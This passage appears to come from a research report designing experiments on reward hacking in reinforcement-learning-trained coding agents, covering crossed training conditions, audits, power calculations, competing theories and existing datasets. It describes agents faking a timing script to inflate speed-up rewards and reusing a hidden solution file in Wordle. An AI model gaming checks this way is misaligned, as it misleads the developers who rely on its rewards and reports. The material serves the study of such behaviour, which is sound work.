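| Reward for an accepted program | Flat, capped speed-up, or uncapped speed-up |

Crossing these settings gives 24 combinations, or 96 training runs with four runs for each. Every run counts towards all four comparisons. Testing one condition at a time with equally large groups would take several times as many runs and could not show whether one condition changes the effect of another.

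Khalifa and colleagues raised models' starting chance of using the exploit by fine-tuning them on solutions that included hacks, but fine-tuning can also change how a model learns later. A cleaner method is to leave the model unchanged and vary whether the prompt's file list mentions the timing script. A pilot study would adjust the wording until the starting rates were close to those the experiment needs.

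Suppose the starting model solves 20% of tasks honestly at either setting. Hacks then make up 0.5% of accepted programs at the low setting and 9% at the high one. The log odds of these shares differ by log 20, or about 3.0. If the log odds grow by 0.05 per step, as in the earlier example, hacks should take over about 60 steps later at the low setting. If leakage is negative, the hacks' share might instead grow at the high setting and shrink at the low one.

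Under the flat reward, the noise family predicts that the hacked share on each prompt will stay at its starting value. A rise within single prompts, beyond sampling error, would be evidence against it. The growth family would be hard to defend if the starting chance of hacking did not affect when hacking began, or if the hacked share moved in the opposite direction from what the measured bias and leakage imply. The multitask family makes no prediction for the flat reward.

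The eight qualities might be memory use, handling of malformed input, clear error messages, leaving the caller's data unchanged, thread safety, readability, documentation, and compatibility with the rest of the project. Different runs should test different qualities, so that a quality doesn't look neglected just because it is hard to achieve.

If a quality competes with the tested qualities for effort, the multitask family predicts that it will end lower in runs that don't test it than in runs that do. Finding no such difference for any quality would be strong evidence against the theory. The other families make no prediction about particular qualities.

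Hacks can hide the effect, because an agent that fakes the clock may leave the original function unchanged, including its documentation and error handling. Researchers should therefore compare quality among programs without hacks as well as among all programs.

Wang and Huang also suggest testing whether the agent behaves as if it has a consistent objective. Researchers would vary the token budget and the number of tokens each quality requires, then look for contradictory choices. For example, the agent might choose mix A when it had enough tokens for mix B, then choose B when A would have required fewer tokens. If such reversals were common, no fixed set of weights could describe the agent, and there would be no distortion index to estimate.

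Wang and Huang proposed testing their prediction about untested qualities by varying the number of tools. Four tools form 6 pairs, and 20 tools form 190.

Extra tools can also distract a model. In *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which studies research agents that call search tools, adding an irrelevant tool substantially lowered the performance of one agent, DeepResearcher. The comparison should therefore subtract the gap that exists before training. If 16 extra tools lower a hidden quality score from 70 to 62 before training and from 74 to 60 afterwards, training has widened the gap by 6 points, from 8 to 14. If training did not widen the gap, that would count against the prediction.

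Two settings can show only the direction of the effect, so researchers would need several more to check whether neglect follows the number of pairs. They would also have to measure the starting hack rate separately with each set of tools, because if the extra tools make the timing script easier to find, the growth family predicts earlier hacking too.

**Bound on reward.** With the uncapped reward, an accepted program earns whatever speed-up the timing script reports, so an agent that fakes the timing can earn any amount. A flat reward would remove that possibility, but it would also lower what a typical hack earns, so less hacking would be unsurprising under any theory.

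Capping the reward prevents the agent from gaining by pursuing extreme scores, while barely changing the typical reward. Researchers would set the cap at the 99th percentile of what the starting model's accepted programs earn. For example, if the chance of earning more than x is 1/x², for x above 1, the cap is 10. It affects one accepted program in 100 and lowers the average reward only from 2 to 1.9.

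If heavy tails cause the collapse, true reward should fall much less with the cap than without it. Similar collapses with and without the cap would count against that explanation, provided the uncapped rewards were heavy-tailed. The growth family's equations assume that every accepted program receives the same reward, so they apply exactly only to the flat reward.

Training with GRPO would hide much of the effect of the cap, because it divides by the spread of each group's rewards. A lone success gets the same advantage whether it earned 4 or 4,000. RLOO, which Wang and colleagues used in their rent-seeking experiments, compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the spread.

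**Testing the geometric family.** This family makes no firm prediction about any one of the four changes, but it can be tested by comparing combinations of them. For each combination, researchers would estimate the correlation between proxy and true reward from the starting model's responses. In the 20% example with a flat reward, the correlation is 0.997 when 0.1% of attempts are hacks and 0.94 when 2% are. If the angle explains the fall, combinations with similar correlations should reach their peak after similar gains in proxy reward, whatever produced the correlation. Consistent differences in those gains would count against the explanation.

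Unlike the angle in the original theory, this correlation depends on what the starting model produces, so a failure would count against the practical version of the theory, not the theorem.

### What each run has to record

| Record | Why |
|---|---|
| Proxy score of every response | Shows the tail of the rewards and the proxy gain |
| Audited correctness of every response, accepted or rejected | Gives the hack rate, hacked share and true reward |
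| Scores for all eight qualities, hidden from training | Shows what the model neglects |
| Saved model weights at regular steps | Allows later estimates of bias and leakage |
| KL divergence for whole responses | Shows how far the model has moved |
| Random seed, prompt order and training settings | Identifies what differed between runs |

The training record alone isn't enough to identify which accepted programs are hacks, so the audits must also use outside information. People should also check random samples of flagged and unflagged programs to estimate how often the automatic audit is wrong.

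Rejected programs need auditing because a verifier may reject correct ones, which Moya and colleagues assume never happens. Reports should also give both the hack rate (the percentage of all attempts that are accepted hacks) and the hacked share (the percentage of accepted programs that are hacks). If acceptance rises from 20% to 60% while the hacked share falls from 20% to 10%, the hack rate still rises from 4% to 6%.

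Saved weights matter most for the growth family, because estimating leakage requires gradients for correct, hacked and rejected responses. At a hack rate of 0.1%, collecting 100 hacks takes about 100,000 attempts. This is feasible for a small model, but experimenters have to plan for it from the start.

KL figures can mislead when it is unclear whether they are totals for whole responses or averages per token. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of hacking in legal reasoning, reports KL, proxy reward and accuracy together at early checkpoints, which few studies do. Between steps 15 and 45, proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL was about 0.001 at step 15 and 0.007 at step 45. If these were totals for whole responses, the √(K/2) limit would allow accuracy to differ by at most about 8 percentage points between the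 two checkpoints, but it fell by 17. The figures are probably averages per token, although the small sample or a different decoding method could also explain the mismatch. Over a 500-token answer, 0.007 per token adds up to about 3.6 nats.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose that researchers want to distinguish a hack rate of 10% from one of 15%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For independent attempts, the number needed in each arm is

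n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, 12.5%. The numerator is (0.917 + 0.393)², or about 1.71, and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 686.

It would be a mistake to train one model per arm and sample 686 attempts from each. Attempts from one run share the same parameters, prompt order and history of lucky discoveries. If the correlation between attempts from the same run is ρ, then m attempts are worth only

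m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 686 attempts from one run are worth about 10, and no number of further attempts from that run would be worth more than 10. The experiment would show that two trained models differ, but not that the change in training caused the difference.

Attempts within one conversation are even more closely linked. Roth and colleagues had agents play series of ten Wordle games while remembering the earlier games, and ran 20 series for each of three models. Once a model had used the hidden solution file, it almost always did so again, perhaps partly because it now knew where the file was. The ten games in a series are therefore far from independent observations.

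The training run is therefore the unit. If the final hack rate varies between runs with standard deviation s, detecting a difference of d takes roughly

runs per arm = 15.7 × (s/d)²

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs if s is 5 points and 251 if s is 20. It takes about 530 if runs either never hack or end up hacking 80% of the time. Final hack rates may well split this way, so they are a poor main outcome for a small experiment.

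Onset is more promising. If onset is roughly normally distributed, the 27% average gap between five-run medians in Deng and colleagues' experiments implies that single runs vary by about 45% of the typical onset. The crossed experiment has 48 runs at each setting of a two-way condition, enough to detect a shift of about 26%, and 32 runs for each type of reward, enough to detect a shift of about 32%. If hacks normally take over after 150 steps, the predicted delay of 60 steps is a 40% shift, which the experiment could detect. An interaction between two conditions would have to be about twice as large as a single effect to be detected.

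These figures assume that the analysis accounts for the other settings. Using the same prompt orders in every arm would help, because order affects onset. Some runs may never reach onset. Deng and colleagues treated the final step as the onset in such runs, which understates how long they went without it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, handles these runs better.

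Researchers should choose one main outcome for each condition in advance. Testing five outcomes in each of four conditions gives 20 tests, and on average one would look significant at the 5% level even if no condition had an effect.

A well-funded academic group could afford this experiment. Deng and colleagues estimate that one run with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 49 hours on a single A100 graphics chip, so 96 runs would take about 4,700 A100-hours. The actual total would be higher because agents that call tools write longer transcripts.

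### Comparing the models on held-out runs

A family of models can fit almost any result if researchers choose its parameters after seeing it. They can set the angle to put a peak where one occurred, and a flexible enough error distribution can reproduce any best-of-n curve. SimHack fits separate numbers for each of 992 prompts, a total of 7,936 for every dimension of its internal representation. That may not be too many, because the ten runs used for the fit contained several hundred thousand attempts, but a close match to those runs would mean little without the test on other recipes.

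A fair comparison would measure as much as possible before training, so that each family of models could have the same small number of fitted parameters, perhaps two. Responses sampled before training can be used to estimate the hacked share, the correlation and the tail of the error distribution. Removing one quality from a program and scoring it again shows how much the reward depends on that quality.

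With 24 combinations, researchers could fit the parameters on 18 and predict the 24 runs in the other six. They should hold out whole combinations, because the model at step 110 is nearly the same as the model at step 100 and so is easy to predict from it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) tested a hacking detector this way, holding out entire pairings of environment and training algorithm.

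Each family should predict probabilities, so that the score penalises false confidence. Suppose one model gives each held-out run a 60% chance of reaching onset by step 200, and a rival gives 90%. If 15 of the 24 runs reach it, the log probability of the results is −15.9 under the first model and −22.3 under the rival, so the results are about 600 times as likely under the first model.

Model families can be compared only on outcomes they both predict. The noise and growth families both predict the hacked share within each prompt, but only the multitask family predicts documentation. Every comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as the average of the runs used for fitting. A family that predicts no better than this baseline has not yet explained anything, even if the other families do worse. Different families may also each be right about part of the same run, since a hack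 can spread while other qualities are neglected. Better predictions on held-out runs would be evidence that a combined model's extra parameters were worth adding.

### Data that already exist

The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected come closest to this experiment. They cover 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million attempts, and the data include the text, reward and behaviour label of each attempt. Before training, the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem in the main set, so their estimates of the starting hack rates are unusually precise. Others could use the data to test whether hacks keep a constant share within each prompt and whether their log odds grow steadily. They could also score qualities that the researchers did not measure, because the text is included.

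However, Deng and colleagues plan to release the data only with a later revision of their paper. The runs do not vary the number of tools or the bound on reward, and the description of the records does not mention KL. Anyone testing the growth equations would also have to relabel the correct solutions that Deng and colleagues counted as hacks.

For smaller experiments, researchers can use the public code from Khalifa and colleagues and from Moya and colleagues. Countdown-Code gives exact true rewards, but researchers have to retrain the models with enough seeds. For RLHF, Wang and colleagues promise to release the code, proxy reward models and all generated responses from their rent-seeking experiments. Their policies answered 500 evaluation prompts every ten steps, which gives about 30,000 scored responses per run. They trained proxies on three amounts of data, up to 80,000 comparisons.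 However, there are only 12 main training runs, and the tasks are ordinary chat.

Other recent datasets are larger or more realistic but contain no training histories, so they cannot show how hacking grew. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 hackable tasks in system administration, machine learning, software engineering and security, with 3,632 hacked attempts and 2,352 legitimate ones by three commercial models. The tasks could supply realistic loopholes for a new training experiment. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several sources into 92,761 examples for testing hack detectors. Its planned release will include about 71,000 of them and code to rebuild the rest, but no model checkpoints. The examples could help to measure the errors of an automatic audit.

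Frontier laboratories publish much less of the data needed to test the formal models. Khalifa and colleagues note that these laboratories train agents in private environments, where measuring true reward is expensive and takes judgement. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic about loopholes that appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. The post is useful evidence of a real problem, but testing a growth law would also require the rates at successive checkpoints.

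A laboratory could release its hacking rates without revealing its tasks. It would need to report the proxy reward, the KL divergence, and the hacked share of a random audited sample at every checkpoint of several smaller runs. Several runs matter because a developer normally trains its largest model only once, so even a complete log of that run would be a single observation.
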